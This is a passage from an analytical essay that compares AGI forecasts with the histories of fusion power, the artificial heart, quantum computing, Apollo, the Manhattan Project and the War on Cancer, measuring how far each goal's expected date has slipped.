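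AGI only half meets the condition of a clear test, because there are precise tests for many of the steps towards it, such as programming benchmarks, but no agreed test for AGI as a whole. Nelson adds that results under controlled conditions have to predict results in use, which is a weak point if Naam is right about the gap between benchmarks and companies' real work. "Virtually any cognitive task" also includes teaching and management, two of the fields in which Nelson sees little improvement over the past century. This is less of a problem than it sounds, because AI only has to match human teachers and managers and can learn from records of what they do, but it will be hard to establish that it has matched them.

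Compared with these two projects, AGI's strongest point is its existing technical core. Most leading systems are built around the transformer, a neural-network design that Google researchers published in 2017, and their developers improve them every few months. The Manhattan Project had no comparable technology to build on in 1942. Critics dispute whether the transformer is the right core for AGI. Engineers reached the Moon by making rockets bigger, but no improvement to the propeller aeroplane would have got them there, because a propeller needs air. If today's models have a limit of that kind, their rapid progress is poor evidence that AGI is close.

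Apollo also didn't have to be worth its price to a customer. NASA landed twelve people on the Moon for $98 billion, and the cost clause in the working definition rules out an AGI on those terms. This makes AGI a harder goal than a demonstration like Apollo. Kennedy's deadline also interrupted what *Why We Can't Solve Big Problems* (MIT Technology Review, 2012) describes as NASA's plan to explore space in stages over several generations. The last crew left the Moon in December 1972, and nobody has landed there since.

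### Successes that people remember

One objection to using the bomb and the Moon landing as guides is that people remember them because they succeeded. Gross and Sampat (2022) note that the wartime office that started American work on atomic fission also ran dozens of other programmes, but that people who want to repeat its success often mention only the Manhattan Project. *Failures in technology forecasting?* raises the same problem with well-known wrong predictions, because a writer looking for striking cases will find some whether they are common or rare.

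The objection is right about success rates, since two famous successes don't show how often such goals fail. But the two cases are still good evidence of how fast an organised effort can move in favourable conditions, because one case is enough to prove that a pace is possible. The objection also applies less to Nelson's account, which is based on comparing successes with failures.

A second kind of selection took place before most of the work began. Governments committed to these goals only when experts told them success was likely. Roosevelt gave his final approval after Fermi's reactor had worked. Eisenhower refused to fund a Moon landing, and in April 1961 Kennedy asked Johnson for a space project "in which we could win". So the bomb's three and a half years and Apollo's eight mostly measure engineering, and leave out the search for a workable idea. Szilard conceived of the chain reaction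 twelve years before the first bomb test, and as late as 1939 Fermi put the odds of achieving one at one in ten.

The founders of AI at Dartmouth in 1956 had no comparable assurance. Applying Apollo's pace to AGI therefore requires knowing when, if ever, someone showed that AGI was feasible. One candidate is November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and set off the present wave of investment. From that date, the Manhattan Project's pace would have produced AGI by the end of May 2026, and Apollo's would produce it by the end of January 2031. The first date has passed without AGI under the working definition. The second is close to the Metaculus median, but it depends on a starting point that many researchers would reject. If nobody has yet shown that AGI is feasible, there is no starting date from which to apply either programme's pace.

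## Controlled fusion: seventy years of moving dates

In November 1952 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, which releases energy by fusing light atomic nuclei, as the Sun does. A secret American programme was already trying to make such reactions run slowly enough for a power station. If proof of feasibility were enough for a goal to be met as quickly as Apollo's was, fusion power would have arrived in the early 1960s, but there is still no fusion power station. Fusion has become the standard example of a deferred goal, meaning one whose expected date is postponed about as fast as time passes.

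### Measuring deferral

If a builder promises in January to finish a house extension in July, and in April promises October instead, the date has moved three months in three months and the wait is still six months. If in April he had promised August, the date would have moved only one month and the wait would have fallen to four months.

The same comparison works for any goal with a series of dated forecasts. Each forecast is a point on a graph, with the year it was made on the horizontal axis and the target date on the vertical axis. The slope of a line through the points is the number of years the target date slips per year. At zero the goal is on schedule, between zero and one it is approaching more slowly than forecast, at one it never gets nearer, and above one it is receding. If the slope *s* is below one, the wait shrinks by 1 − *s* years every year, so a wait of *W* years would take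 *W*/(1 − *s*) years to run out. A goal thirty years away with a slope of 0.5 would take sixty years.

In *Fusion power's future*, Turchi (2022) recalls sixty years of briefings that put the reactor ten years away when the research was ten years old, twenty years away when it was twenty, and so on. The predicted date therefore moved two years later for each year that passed, a slope of two. This is one physicist's memory, offered as an improvement on an old joke, so it needs checking against dated forecasts.

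### What a fusion reactor has to achieve

The easiest fuel to fuse is a mixture of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. Their nuclei repel each other, so they fuse only when they collide very fast, which in practice means heating the fuel to between 100 and 350 million degrees. The hot fuel, called a plasma, must be dense enough for collisions to be frequent, and it must hold its heat long enough for the reactions to release as much energy as was used to heat it. Physicists call the time it holds its heat the confinement time. *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2021) explains how the British engineer John Lawson related these quantities to the energy a reactor could yield.

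The usual single measure of progress is the triple product, which is temperature multiplied by density and confinement time. ITER, an experimental reactor that 35 countries are building in France, is a tokamak, a ring-shaped chamber in which magnets hold the plasma away from the walls. Its designers are aiming for about 230 million degrees (20 kiloelectronvolts, or keV), 10²⁰ nuclei per cubic metre and a confinement time of 3.7 seconds, which gives a triple product of 7.4 × 10²¹ keV·s/m³. Laser fusion instead uses extremely dense fuel that stays together for less than a billionth of a second.

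The main measure of a fusion experiment is its gain, Q, which is the fusion energy released divided by the energy put into heating the fuel. A Q of one is breakeven. Q leaves out the electricity needed to run the lasers or heaters, so a power station needs a much higher figure.

### Forecasts since 1955

In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha, who chaired the first United Nations conference on atomic energy, predicted controlled fusion within two decades. *History of Prime Movers and Future Implications* (2021) cites a 1960 report that expected about 250 fusion power stations in Europe in twenty years. Science News' *50 years on, nuclear fusion still hasn’t delivered clean energy* reprints a forecast from 1968 by David Rose, a nuclear engineer. He thought that full-scale development could begin within five years and that fusion might reach the grid 20 to 30 years after that. For the American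 targets from 1976 to 1990 the main source is Dean (2004), in *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program*. Stephen Dean chaired the task force that wrote the 1976 plan. The two most recent dates come from a collection of published forecasts by Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023), in *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?*

| Made in | Forecaster | Event | Expected date | Years ahead |
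|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1955 | Homi Bhabha | A method of controlled fusion | 1975 | 20 |
| 1960 | Report on Europe | About 250 power stations | 1980 | 20 |
| 1968 | David Rose | Power on the grid | 1993–2003 | 25–35 |
| 1976 | US planners, if funded | Demonstration reactor | 1998 | 22 |
| 1980 | US Congress | Demonstration reactor | 2000 | 20 |
| 1990 | US advisory committee | Demonstration reactor | 2025 | 35 |
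| 2012 | European roadmap | Fusion electricity | 2050 | 38 |
| 2021 | US National Academies | Pilot plant | 2040 | 19 |

Between 1976 and 2021, the American target date for fusion slipped by 42 years, an average of 0.93 years per year. This slightly understates the delay, because the 2021 target was for a pilot plant, a less ambitious goal than the earlier demonstration reactor. The date also slipped unevenly, moving 25 years during the 1980s alone.

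Takeda and his colleagues found 45 publications from 1986 to 2022 that estimated the number of years until fusion, and fitted lines to the estimates. On the measure used here, the slopes are about 0.75 for a demonstration plant and 0.57 for a commercial one. (The article's discussion swaps the two, and these figures follow its regression table.) Neither slope's difference from one is statistically significant. Extending the lines until the wait reaches zero gives a commercial plant in about 2100 and a demonstration plant in about 2105, although the demonstration plant should come first.

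The data are also poor. About a dozen entries, nearly all of them for commercial fusion, only repeat the joke that fusion is always thirty or fifty years away. One is a 2011 book that was meant to dispel that idea but is counted as a fifty-year forecast. The demonstration series is cleaner, and a curve fits it better than a line. By that curve, researchers thought fusion was 27.8 years away in about 2013 and 17.8 years away in 2023, so the expected date stayed near 2041 for a decade. Takeda and colleagues conclude that the joke is out of date, but one decade of a steady date is weak evidence after sixty years of moving ones.

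### The 1976 plan and the money that followed

The U.S. Energy Research and Development Administration's *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976) is the most useful of the old forecasts because it tied each date to a budget. It set out five funding paths, which it called Logics.

| Path | Demonstration reactor | Total cost from 1978, in 1978 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| I. Level effort | Perhaps never | not given |
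| II. Moderate growth | Early 21st century | $16.2 billion |
| III. Aggressive | 1998 | $15.5 billion |
| IV. Accelerated | Early to mid-1990s | $14.8 billion |
| V. Maximum effort | About 1990 | $20.1 billion |

Apart from the crash programme, the faster programmes were slightly cheaper, because a slow programme has to cover its laboratories' running costs for longer. In October 1980 Congress adopted the plan's general aim in an act that called for a $20 billion, 20-year effort. The energy crisis was ending, and the government never implemented the act. Spending held up for a few years and then fell.

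*OFES and DP Budgets for Fusion, 1953-2002*, a table from the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, shows that the United States spent about $3.5 billion on magnetic fusion from fiscal year 1978 to 1990, in 1978 dollars. Logic III called for $8.8 billion over the same years and Logic II for $5.8 billion. In 1990 the programme received $173 million instead of the $746 million planned under Logic III. From 1953 to 2000 the United States spent roughly $18 billion on magnetic fusion in 2008 dollars, less than the Manhattan Project cost.

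The same thing happened in the 1990s. *A Plan for the Development of Magnetic Fusion Energy* (1990), by the heads of the American fusion laboratories, projected a demonstration plant in 2020 if budgets rose to about $600 million a year. Budgets never exceeded about $350 million, and Congress cut them by about 40% for 1996. *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program* (Rowberg, 2000), a history by a congressional researcher, finds that Congress kept praising the goal throughout. The twenty years in the 1980 act was the most optimistic time frame Congress ever considered, and by the early 1980s committees were citing 40 to 50 years.

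The 1976 forecast of 1998 depended on funding that never came, so the missed date doesn't show whether fusion scientists were right or too optimistic.

### What improved

Fusion physics, meanwhile, advanced quickly by the field's own measure. The figures below come from *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2025). Hsu works for a venture fund that backs fusion companies, but the paper's historical data come from published experiments.

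| Machine | Year | Triple product (keV·s/m³) |
|---|---|---|
| ZETA, Britain | 1957 | 9 × 10¹⁴ |
| T-3, Soviet Union | 1969 | 2 × 10¹⁶ |
| Alcator A, United States | 1978 | 2.4 × 10¹⁹ |
| TFTR, United States | 1995 | 7.9 × 10²⁰ |
| ITER, projected | 2039 | 7.4 × 10²¹ |

From 1957 to 1995 the triple product rose nearly 900,000-fold, doubling about every two years. No tokamak has since beaten the 1995 figure, set by TFTR, and ITER needs about nine times as much. The next step required a far bigger machine, and Congress closed TFTR in 1997 instead of funding one. The highest gain in a magnetic machine also dates from 1997, when JET, a European tokamak in England, reached 0.63.

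The triple product is an imperfect guide, because extra density or confinement time can't make up for a low temperature. The American experiment MagLIF has passed 10²¹, but its fuel was only about 30 million degrees, far too cold for breakeven.

Laser fusion passed breakeven on 5 December 2022, when the National Ignition Facility reached a gain of 1.5. In April 2025 it reached 4.13. Dean in 2004 had given the date for ignition there as "some time around 2010", so it came about twelve years late. In 2022 the lasers drew roughly 300 megajoules of electricity to deliver two megajoules to the target. A power station would also have to fire more than once a second, and Rafelski and Steinmetz (2026), in *Science of Nuclear Fusion*, note that no laser of that energy can yet do so.

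### ITER and the companies in 2026

When ITER's partners signed the agreement to build it in 2006, they expected its first plasma in 2016. The 2010 schedule moved that to 2019, and the 2016 schedule moved it to 2025. In 2024 the organisation dropped the brief first test in favour of a fuller start to research in 2034. The start of operations had slipped eighteen years in eighteen years. The date for burning deuterium and tritium slipped slightly more slowly, by twelve years in fourteen, from 2027 in the 2010 schedule to 2039 in the 2024 one.

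Private companies offer earlier dates. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, in Massachusetts, is building a small tokamak called SPARC with much stronger magnets than ITER's. In 2021 the company expected SPARC to start in 2025, and Wurzel and Hsu list it for 2027. Helion has contracted to supply Microsoft with fusion electricity from 2028. Manheimer (2024), in *Fusion It is time to color outside the lines*, collects past promises, including breakeven at Helion by 2017, a commercial reactor from TAE between 2015 and 2020, and a Lockheed prototype within five years of 2014. None of them came true, though Manheimer expects all the start-ups to fail and so had reason to pick the worst cases.

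In September 2026 Rafelski and Steinmetz wrote that no magnetically confined plasma had ever released more fusion energy than was used to heat it. They regard ITER as an obstacle to better ideas, some of which they propose themselves. Their other main complaint, about tritium supply, is harder to dismiss. A large power station would burn about 160 kilograms of tritium a year, while the laboratories they list hold less than 100 grams each. The station would have to make its own tritium by catching neutrons in lithium, and no plant has done that at scale.

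### Money or physics

Some attribute this record to governments never paying for fusion, and others to plasma proving harder to control than anyone had foreseen. Judging by the dates, each explanation seems right about a different period.

The difficulty of the physics best explains the missed forecasts before 1970. Dean writes that plasma proved much harder to contain in magnetic fields than scientists had hoped, and this was one reason the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union declassified their research in 1958. Between the 1960 and 1968 forecasts, the expected date slipped by about 18 years. American spending on magnetic fusion fell by about a third in real terms over the same period, so funding cuts may explain part of the delay.

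Changes in funding are consistent with how the expected date for fusion power moved over the next two decades. The date barely moved from 1968 to 1980, and American spending on magnetic fusion rose more than sixfold in real terms between 1971 and 1977. Spending then halved between 1978 and 1990, and the date slipped from 2000 to 2025. *History of Prime Movers and Future Implications* claims that spending $30 billion a year since 1980 would probably have started a fusion revolution by the turn of the century. This is a guess, and even the most expensive path in the 1976 plan would have cost only $20 billion in total.

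Neither explanation covers ITER very well. Its schedule slipped after governments had committed the money, and much of the delay came from faulty components, such as cracked cooling pipes and vacuum-vessel sections that did not fit together. Such problems are common in large, first-of-a-kind machines.

The National Ignition Facility is the best evidence against a purely financial account of fusion's delays. The government paid for it, and computer simulations predicted ignition. The first campaign, which ended in 2012, fell well short because the fuel pellets did not collapse as evenly as in the simulations, and ignition took another decade. Underfunding can also hide such surprises. The Energy Research Advisory Board's *Report of the Technical Panel on Magnetic Fusion* (1986) urged the government to build a burning-plasma experiment partly to find out whether "unanticipated phenomena" would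 change fusion's prospects. The government never built it, so forty years later nobody knows how a magnetically confined plasma behaves when it mostly heats itself.

### What each explanation implies for AGI

If fusion was late mainly for lack of money, its record is weak evidence about AGI, whose funding has grown enormously. The decades in which AI researchers had small budgets would also be weak evidence that AGI is hard. One way to adjust for this is to count effort instead of years. But a forecast that depends on funding can fail if the funding is cut. The American fusion budget halved in twelve years because oil became cheap and politicians lost interest, although the experiments were going well. A forecast of AGI by 2030 that relies on rising spending should also estimate the chance that spending stops rising.

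If unforeseen physics caused the delays, more money would mainly have revealed the obstacles sooner. The triple product doubled every two years for almost four decades without producing a reactor, so an AI benchmark could also improve smoothly for a long time while a large gap remained. Lawson's work showed fusion researchers how far they had to go, but AI researchers have no equivalent threshold, so their forecasts should, if anything, be less certain.

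One clear advantage for AI developers is that they can train a new model in months, while fusion researchers have often waited ten years or more for a new machine. The kind of unforeseen obstacle that delayed the National Ignition Facility by a decade might delay an AI company much less, provided that small or medium-sized experiments can expose it.

Measured by slope, AGI is not currently a deferred goal. In the AI Impacts surveys, the expected date moved 19 years earlier between 2016 and 2024, a slope of about −2.4. Over a longer period, AGI looks more like fusion. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that machines would be able to do any work a man could do within twenty years. The latest survey's date for a similar milestone is 2042, so the expected date has moved 57 years later in 59 years. This figure is rough because it compares one optimist's prediction with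 a survey median. The recent shift toward earlier dates also does not prove that the deferral has ended. Fusion's expected wait fell from about thirty years in 1968 to twenty in 1980, then rose to thirty-five by 1990.

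## The total artificial heart and quantum computing

Like fusion, the artificial heart was an American goal of that period whose date kept moving. In 1963 prominent medical researchers told Congress that they could develop one with more money, especially for engineering, and the next year the National Heart Institute opened a programme with $581,000. According to the Institute of Medicine's *A Chronology of the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute Artificial Heart*, the aim was a totally implantable mechanical heart. The National Heart Institute's advisers thought the remaining problems were largely ones of engineering, and recommended the approach that NASA was using to reach the Moon.

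*The Artificial Heart* (Lubeck and Bunker 1982), a study for Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, describes the resulting five-year plan of early 1965. The plan allowed a year to survey the field, a year for design, two years for prototypes, and a year to test the heart and set standards for mass production. Michael DeBakey, a leading heart surgeon of the time, thought success would take three to ten years.

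### How far the heart's date has moved

The table lists four later statements about when the heart would be ready. The 1972 forecast comes from The Harvard Crimson and the 2025 one from the Texas Heart Institute.

| Made in | Forecaster | Event | Expected date | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | Programme plan | Tested heart, ready for mass production | 1970 | 5 |
| 1972 | Lowell Harmison, head of the programme | Nuclear-powered heart ready for consideration of human trials | about 1980 | 8 |
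| 1982 | Most common forecast, per Lubeck and Bunker | Fully implantable heart for long-term use | "many years away" | not given |
| 2025 | Chris Hayward, Victor Chang Cardiac Research Institute | Artificial heart as the alternative when no donor heart is available | by 2035 | 10 |

Between 1965 and 2025, the expected date for a total artificial heart slipped by 65 years, or about 1.1 years per year, and the expected wait grew from five years to ten. This rate is rough because it compares two enthusiasts' forecasts of slightly different events, but the date has slipped at least as fast as fusion's did.

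Whether the programme reached its goal depends on how the goal is defined. In October 1965 a magazine predicted that an artificial heart could be pumping inside a human chest within five years. This came true in 1969, when Denton Cooley, a surgeon in Houston, kept a patient alive on one for 64 hours until a donor heart arrived, though the patient died 32 hours after the transplant. Science News' *In 1965, hopes were high for artificial hearts* gives 1982 as the date of the first implant, which is right only for a device meant to be permanent. That year William DeVries, a surgeon at the University of Utah, implanted the Jarvik-7 in Barney Clark, who was dying of heart failure. Clark lived for 112 days, connected to a 400-pound air compressor.

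The artificial heart implanted in 1982 did not meet the goal because it relied on an external compressor, and the proposers had specified a fully implantable heart, including its power source. By that standard, the goal is still unmet after 62 years.

### Clotting, infection, wear and power

Blood tends to clot when it touches an artificial surface or stagnates in a corner of a pump. A clot that breaks loose can block an artery in the brain and cause a stroke, and the drugs that prevent clots make patients bleed. In 1969 a task force for the heart institute called blood-compatible materials the programme's most serious technical problem.

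Infection enters where a wire or an air hose passes through the skin. The task force knew of no way to use either without exposing the patient to potentially lethal infections. Putting everything inside the body would remove that entry point, but then the power source would have to fit there too.

Wear is a problem because an artificial heart that imitates a natural one has a flexible lining that bends more than once a second, or more than 300 million times in ten years. A crack in the lining can kill the patient. The same material must also not cause blood clots.

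An artificial heart needs power day and night. In the 1960s many researchers favoured a small plutonium engine, but in 1973 a panel convened to consider the heart's social effects strongly advised against it, and the programme stopped nuclear research the next year. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that developers were planning to send electricity through intact skin, as in a transformer, to a patient carrying rechargeable batteries.

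The planners had cited the cardiac pacemaker as a sign that their goal was feasible, but early pacemakers did not last as long as their makers had promised, which was about five years per battery. Lubeck and Bunker report that the average system lasted only about six months in the first three years of use, and that pacemakers did not reach the promised life until lithium batteries arrived in 1975. A permanent artificial heart is harder to improve by trial and error, because proving that it lasts ten years in a patient takes ten years. Engineers can speed up the device's bending on a test bench, but not the body's reaction to it.

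The programme missed its 1970 target even though its budget rose from $500,000 in 1964 to $8 million in 1967. Lubeck and Bunker attribute the failure to the assumption that the basic science already existed. James Shannon, director of the National Institutes of Health, had doubted this early on. In 1966 he wrote that total heart replacement was not feasible at the time, and that concentrating on it would hold back other ways of reducing deaths from heart disease.

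The programme gradually moved to a smaller goal, a pump that helps the left side of the natural heart. In 1988 Claude Lenfant, the director of the heart institute, suspended work on the total heart because the assist pumps were nearly ready for human trials and he could not pay for both. Two senators pressed the agency until it restored the money. Money was short by then, but the assist pumps had also proved easier to develop. American regulators have allowed some of them as a permanent treatment since 2002.

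### Artificial hearts in 2026

Surgeons use an artificial heart either as a bridge, which keeps a patient alive until a donor heart is available, or as a permanent replacement. Today's devices have been much more successful as bridges.

Surgeons gave the Jarvik-7 to five patients as a permanent heart between 1982 and 1985. One lived for 620 days, according to *Evolution of Artificial Hearts*, a medical history, but complications killed essentially all of them. The device did better as a temporary heart for patients awaiting a transplant. By April 1989 surgeons had used it in 92 patients, of whom 63 received donor hearts and 35 survived.

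The SynCardia heart, a descendant of the Jarvik-7, still runs on compressed air from a driver outside the body. Picard Medical (2026), which owns its maker, reports more than 2,100 implants and describes a patient who lived on the device for 1,636 days before a transplant in February 2026. American regulators have approved it only as a bridge to transplant. *Contemporary Mechanical Support Devices for Temporary and Long-Term Applications*, a medical review, summarises a study of 47 patients who spent more than a year on it. Of these, 72% received a successful transplant, but 53% had a systemic infection and 19% had a clot that blocked a blood vessel. The device failed in 10%, and two people died when a membrane ruptured. These figures reflect all the original barriers except power, which still has to come from outside the body.

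Aeson, from the French company Carmat, is lined with animal tissue to prevent clots. Its inventor, the surgeon Alain Carpentier, patented a first design in 1988 and hoped the device would eventually replace heart transplants. Boursorama's *Alain Carpentier, l'as du coeur* reports that the device was presented as permanent at its first implant in 2013, and that the patient died 74 days later when it failed. National Geographic's *Le pari du cœur artificiel français est-il en passe d’être perdu ?* (2025) puts the project's cost at €550 million over 35 years. The surgeon Erwan Flécher, who took part in Aeson's main trial, told the magazine that the artificial heart was a myth people were still chasing.

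That trial tested Aeson as a bridge to transplant. CARMAT's *EFICAS Study Results Confirm the Clinical Performance of the Aeson Total Artificial* (2026) reports that 40 of 55 patients (73%) met the target, which was to survive 180 days on the device or receive a transplant within that time, without a disabling stroke or a serious device fault. This is a clear improvement on the 38% benchmark from earlier artificial hearts, though the trial had no control group and does not show how long Aeson lasts. The original company went into liquidation in January 2026, and a successor now makes the device, which still needs a permanent connection to an external power supply.

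BiVACOR, the newest of the three, has no bending parts to wear out. Its only moving part is a disc that spins in a magnetic field without touching anything. BiVACOR's *News Releases* report that all five patients in its first American study, in 2024, went on to transplants, and that regulators allowed 15 more patients. An Australian patient became the first to leave hospital with the device and spent 105 days on it, according to Walter's *Patient discharged with total artificial heart for first time*. Nobody has yet relied on the device for years, though the design may well last that long.

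The AbioCor came closest to what the programme had set out to build in 1964. Its maker, Abiomed, was one of the four contractors whose funding the senators had saved. Surgeons first implanted the device, which received its power through intact skin, in 2001. Fourteen patients received it in a trial, and the longest survivor lived for about 17 months. Regulators approved it for limited use in 2006, but Abiomed later abandoned it. For now, a permanent replacement exists only as this commercially failed prototype and as a stated goal of companies whose devices keep patients alive until a transplant.

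### Qubits and the error threshold

Quantum computing has also missed its early target dates, but some of its requirements have since become easier to meet. In the early 1980s, the physicist Richard Feynman argued that a machine built on quantum physics could simulate molecules and materials that are too complex for ordinary computers. In 1994, the mathematician Peter Shor found that such a machine could also factor very large numbers quickly, which would break RSA, an encryption method whose security depends on factoring being hard. Factoring a 2,048-bit RSA number is a convenient goal to track because anyone can check the answer by multiplying the factors.

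An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1. A quantum bit, or qubit, has a number called an amplitude for each of the two values, and squaring the size of an amplitude gives the probability of reading that value. Amplitudes can be negative, so two routes to the same answer can cancel out. The steps of a quantum algorithm make the amplitudes of wrong answers mostly cancel and those of right answers add up. Magyar Hírlap's *Kvantumszámítógépek* (2026), a Hungarian explainer, warns that the popular picture of a machine trying every answer at once is misleading.

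Heat, stray fields and imperfect controls disturb the amplitudes. A good machine makes roughly one error in a thousand operations, but breaking RSA-2048 takes billions of operations. Engineers therefore spread the information in one reliable "logical" qubit across many unreliable "physical" ones.

The principle is easiest to see with ordinary bits. A computer can store a 0 as 000 and a 1 as 111, and read the value by majority vote. If each bit flips independently with probability *p*, the vote is wrong when at least two of the three flip, which has probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³. If *p* is 10%, the vote fails 2.8% of the time. If *p* is 60%, it fails 65% of the time, which is worse than using a single bit. The error threshold is the value of *p* below which the extra bits help, here 50%.

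Qubits need a subtler scheme, because reading one destroys its amplitudes. The machine instead checks whether groups of neighbouring qubits are consistent with one another, which exposes an error without revealing the stored value. These checks also make mistakes, so the threshold is far lower. For the most studied scheme, the surface code, it is about 1%. The code arranges qubits in a square grid, and a grid of width *d* uses 2*d*² − 1 physical qubits. Its error rate per round of checks is roughly

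0.1 × (*p* / threshold)^((*d* + 1)/2)

If *p* is 0.1%, a tenth of the threshold, each widening of the grid by two cuts errors tenfold. A grid 25 wide uses 1,249 physical qubits and would make about one error in a hundred trillion rounds.

### The falling cost of breaking RSA-2048

The best-known estimate of what Shor's method needs is in Gidney and Ekerå's *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* (2019). The number of qubits multiplied by the running time was a hundred times smaller for their design than for comparable earlier ones. The table's logical-qubit and gate figures for 2019 come from putting 2,048 bits into the 2019 paper's formulas. Craig Gidney, who works at Google, returned to the problem in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million* (2025).

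| | 2019 estimate | 2025 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Physical qubits | 20 million | under 1 million |
| Running time | 8 hours | under a week |
| Logical qubits | about 6,200 | 1,399 |
| Toffoli gates, a costly three-qubit operation | about 2.6 billion | 6.5 billion |
| Assumed error rate per operation | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Both estimates assume the same hardware, so the twentyfold fall in qubits came entirely from better methods. Gidney used approximate arithmetic that needs fewer logical qubits, stored idle ones more densely, and found a more compact way to prepare the special states that Toffoli gates consume. But the new design takes up to twenty times as long to run, so the number of qubits multiplied by the running time is about the same as before. The gain is still large, because an attacker can wait a week but cannot buy a machine with 20 million qubits.

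By a rough comparison, the falling requirement has narrowed the gap about as much as larger chips have. In 2019 Google's best-known chip had 53 qubits, about 380,000 times too few for that year's estimate. IBM's largest chip, from December 2023, has 1,121, about 900 times too few for the 2025 estimate. The number of qubits on a chip grew about twentyfold, and the number required shrank about twentyfold. This comparison overstates the hardware progress, because IBM's chip was noisier than the estimates assume.

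### Roadmaps and results

The early roadmaps were too optimistic. In 2002 a panel of physicists wrote one for an American intelligence research agency. Its targets were to correct errors repeatedly in a single logical qubit by 2007, and to run a simple algorithm on several logical qubits, using about 50 physical ones, by 2012. Researchers achieved repeated correction in about 2021, about fourteen years late. They ran algorithms on several logical qubits in 2023 at the earliest, at least eleven years late.

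Targets for the raw number of qubits went better. In 2020 IBM promised to build a chip with more than a thousand qubits in 2023, and it did, but more qubits alone were of little use while error rates stayed high.

The most important result came from Google's Willow chip in 2024. Widening the surface-code grid from three to five, and then to seven, cut the error rate by slightly more than half each time. The qubits were therefore below the threshold, so adding more of them reduced errors, but the margin was small. At that rate, a logical qubit with one error in a million rounds would need a grid 27 wide, or 1,457 physical qubits. Quantinuum's Helios, which uses electrically charged atoms, has since recorded about five uncorrectable errors per million rounds, compared with about 1,400 for Willow, though each round takes much longer on that type of machine.

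These results changed some careful observers' minds. Jacobs's *Quantum computing made measurable progress toward real-world use in 2025* quotes Joe Altepeter, who runs the assessment of rival designs at DARPA, the American defence research agency. He thought it more likely than not that somebody would build an industrially useful quantum computer, a conclusion he had not expected to reach by the end of 2025. His reviewers had found "huge obstacles" in every design but none that ruled out success. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist known for criticizing exaggerated claims in the field, said that the main hardware components seemed to be roughly in place, but that the engineering questions were enormous and new algorithms were still essential.

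Developers' target dates now cluster around 2029. Quantinuum (2026) plans its first fully fault-tolerant machine, Apollo, for that year, a year earlier than it promised in September 2024. IBM announced Starling, a machine with 200 logical qubits, in 2025 and has kept its target of 2029. D-Wave expects to have 100 logical qubits by 2032, according to Lupa.cz's *Nový kvantový čip od Microsoftu, zranitelnosti postkvantových šifer*. Even if it arrives on schedule, Starling would have only a seventh of the logical qubits in Gidney's design.

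Companies have a commercial reason to announce early dates, and none of these dates has arrived yet. El Balad's *الحوسبة الكمومية تحتاج خمس سنوات على الأقل للتفوق على الحواسيب الفائقة*, an Arabic account of an analysis by Dan Olds in The Register, is less optimistic. After a supercomputing conference in November 2026, Olds judged quantum computers to be at least five years from outperforming supercomputers. He takes 300 logical qubits as a mid-range requirement for basic scientific modelling, which would take 150,000 physical qubits at 500 per logical qubit. Newer error-correcting codes might need only 10 to 50 physical qubits per logical qubit. IBM is building Starling around such a code, but these codes require long-range connections between qubits that most present chips lack.

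### Why a date moves

The expected date for a total artificial heart slipped because researchers had underestimated what it required. They began with a pumping problem and found that they also needed a new material, a way to deliver power without a wound, and proof of ten years' reliability. A growing list of requirements delays a goal even while the devices improve, as the SynCardia and Aeson hearts did. Quantum computing researchers made the same mistake until about 2020. Since then, the expected dates have held steady or moved slightly earlier, partly because of methods that let a smaller machine do the same job.

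Forecasts for AGI, like those for quantum computing, have recently moved earlier. Each new round of the AI Impacts survey has produced an earlier date than the one before, and the Metaculus median also moved earlier over the past year. In both fields, this followed a long period in which early predictions failed.

The direction of the revisions does not show what caused them. A line-by-line comparison of Gidney's two estimates shows that the methods improved while the assumed hardware stayed the same. The AGI surveys give only dates, which could have moved because AGI needs less than researchers once thought, because AI systems are improving faster than expected, or because researchers have been influenced by the general optimism. The target date for the artificial heart may also have moved earlier at first. Time's 1967 article *Surgery* gives 1972 as the target that officials chose in 1963,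 while the 1965 plan aimed for 1970. Within about a year of that plan, officials had abandoned their target as unrealistic.

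## The War on Cancer: a goal reached in part

In January 1971 President Nixon asked Congress for an extra $100 million to look for a cure for cancer. The National Cancer Institute's short history, *National Cancer Act of 1971*, quotes his call for the "concentrated effort that split the atom and took man to the moon". Cancer is still the second most common cause of death in the United States, where it killed 613,352 people in 2023. But its age-adjusted death rate has fallen by about a third since 1991.

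A goal that covers many separate problems can be partly attained, whereas Apollo could not have been one-third successful. Partial attainment means that the effort has solved some of the problems the goal covers, or has moved some way along a scale, without reaching the endpoint, so neither "reached" nor "failed" describes the result.

### The promises of 1971

Campaigners made the boldest promises. In a 1969 newspaper advertisement, the Citizens Committee for the Conquest of Cancer asked, "Why don't we try to conquer cancer by America's 200th birthday?" That gave researchers until July 1976 to make cancer as rare as smallpox, diphtheria and polio. At the time of the advertisement, drugs could cure 4 of about 200 types of cancer. The committee quoted Sidney Farber, a past president of the American Cancer Society, who thought that a cure was close and that the country lacked only the will,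 money and planning that had gone into the Moon landing.

Mary Lasker, the philanthropist who led the campaign, argued that if doctors could cure childhood leukaemia, they could cure other cancers. According to Retro Report, she reacted angrily when the oncologist James Holland told her that the field needed more basic science. Time's *The Politics of Cancer* describes other scientists' objection that nobody had a unified understanding of cancer like the one physicists had of fission. The biologist Sol Spiegelman compared the plan to attempting a Moon landing without knowing Newton's laws.

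Congress promised much less in *The National Cancer Act of 1971* (1971), which authorised about $1.6 billion over three years and 15 new research centres but set no date and did not mention a cure. Congress found only that new scientific leads "may significantly advance the time" when doctors would have better means of prevention and treatment. Nixon was also cautious when he signed the act that December. The Cancer History Project's *Speeches, footage, and dispatches from Dec. 23, 1971* reproduces his statement that the rate of progress in medical research "cannot be predicted with confidence" and his remark that he did not want to raise false hopes.

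The advertisement's goal had failed by 1976, when the death rate was still rising. Congress's goal has been met, but almost any progress would have met it. Judging the War on Cancer by the endpoint its proposers named therefore gives two answers, because the campaigners and the legislators named different ones.

### Scoring the dated targets

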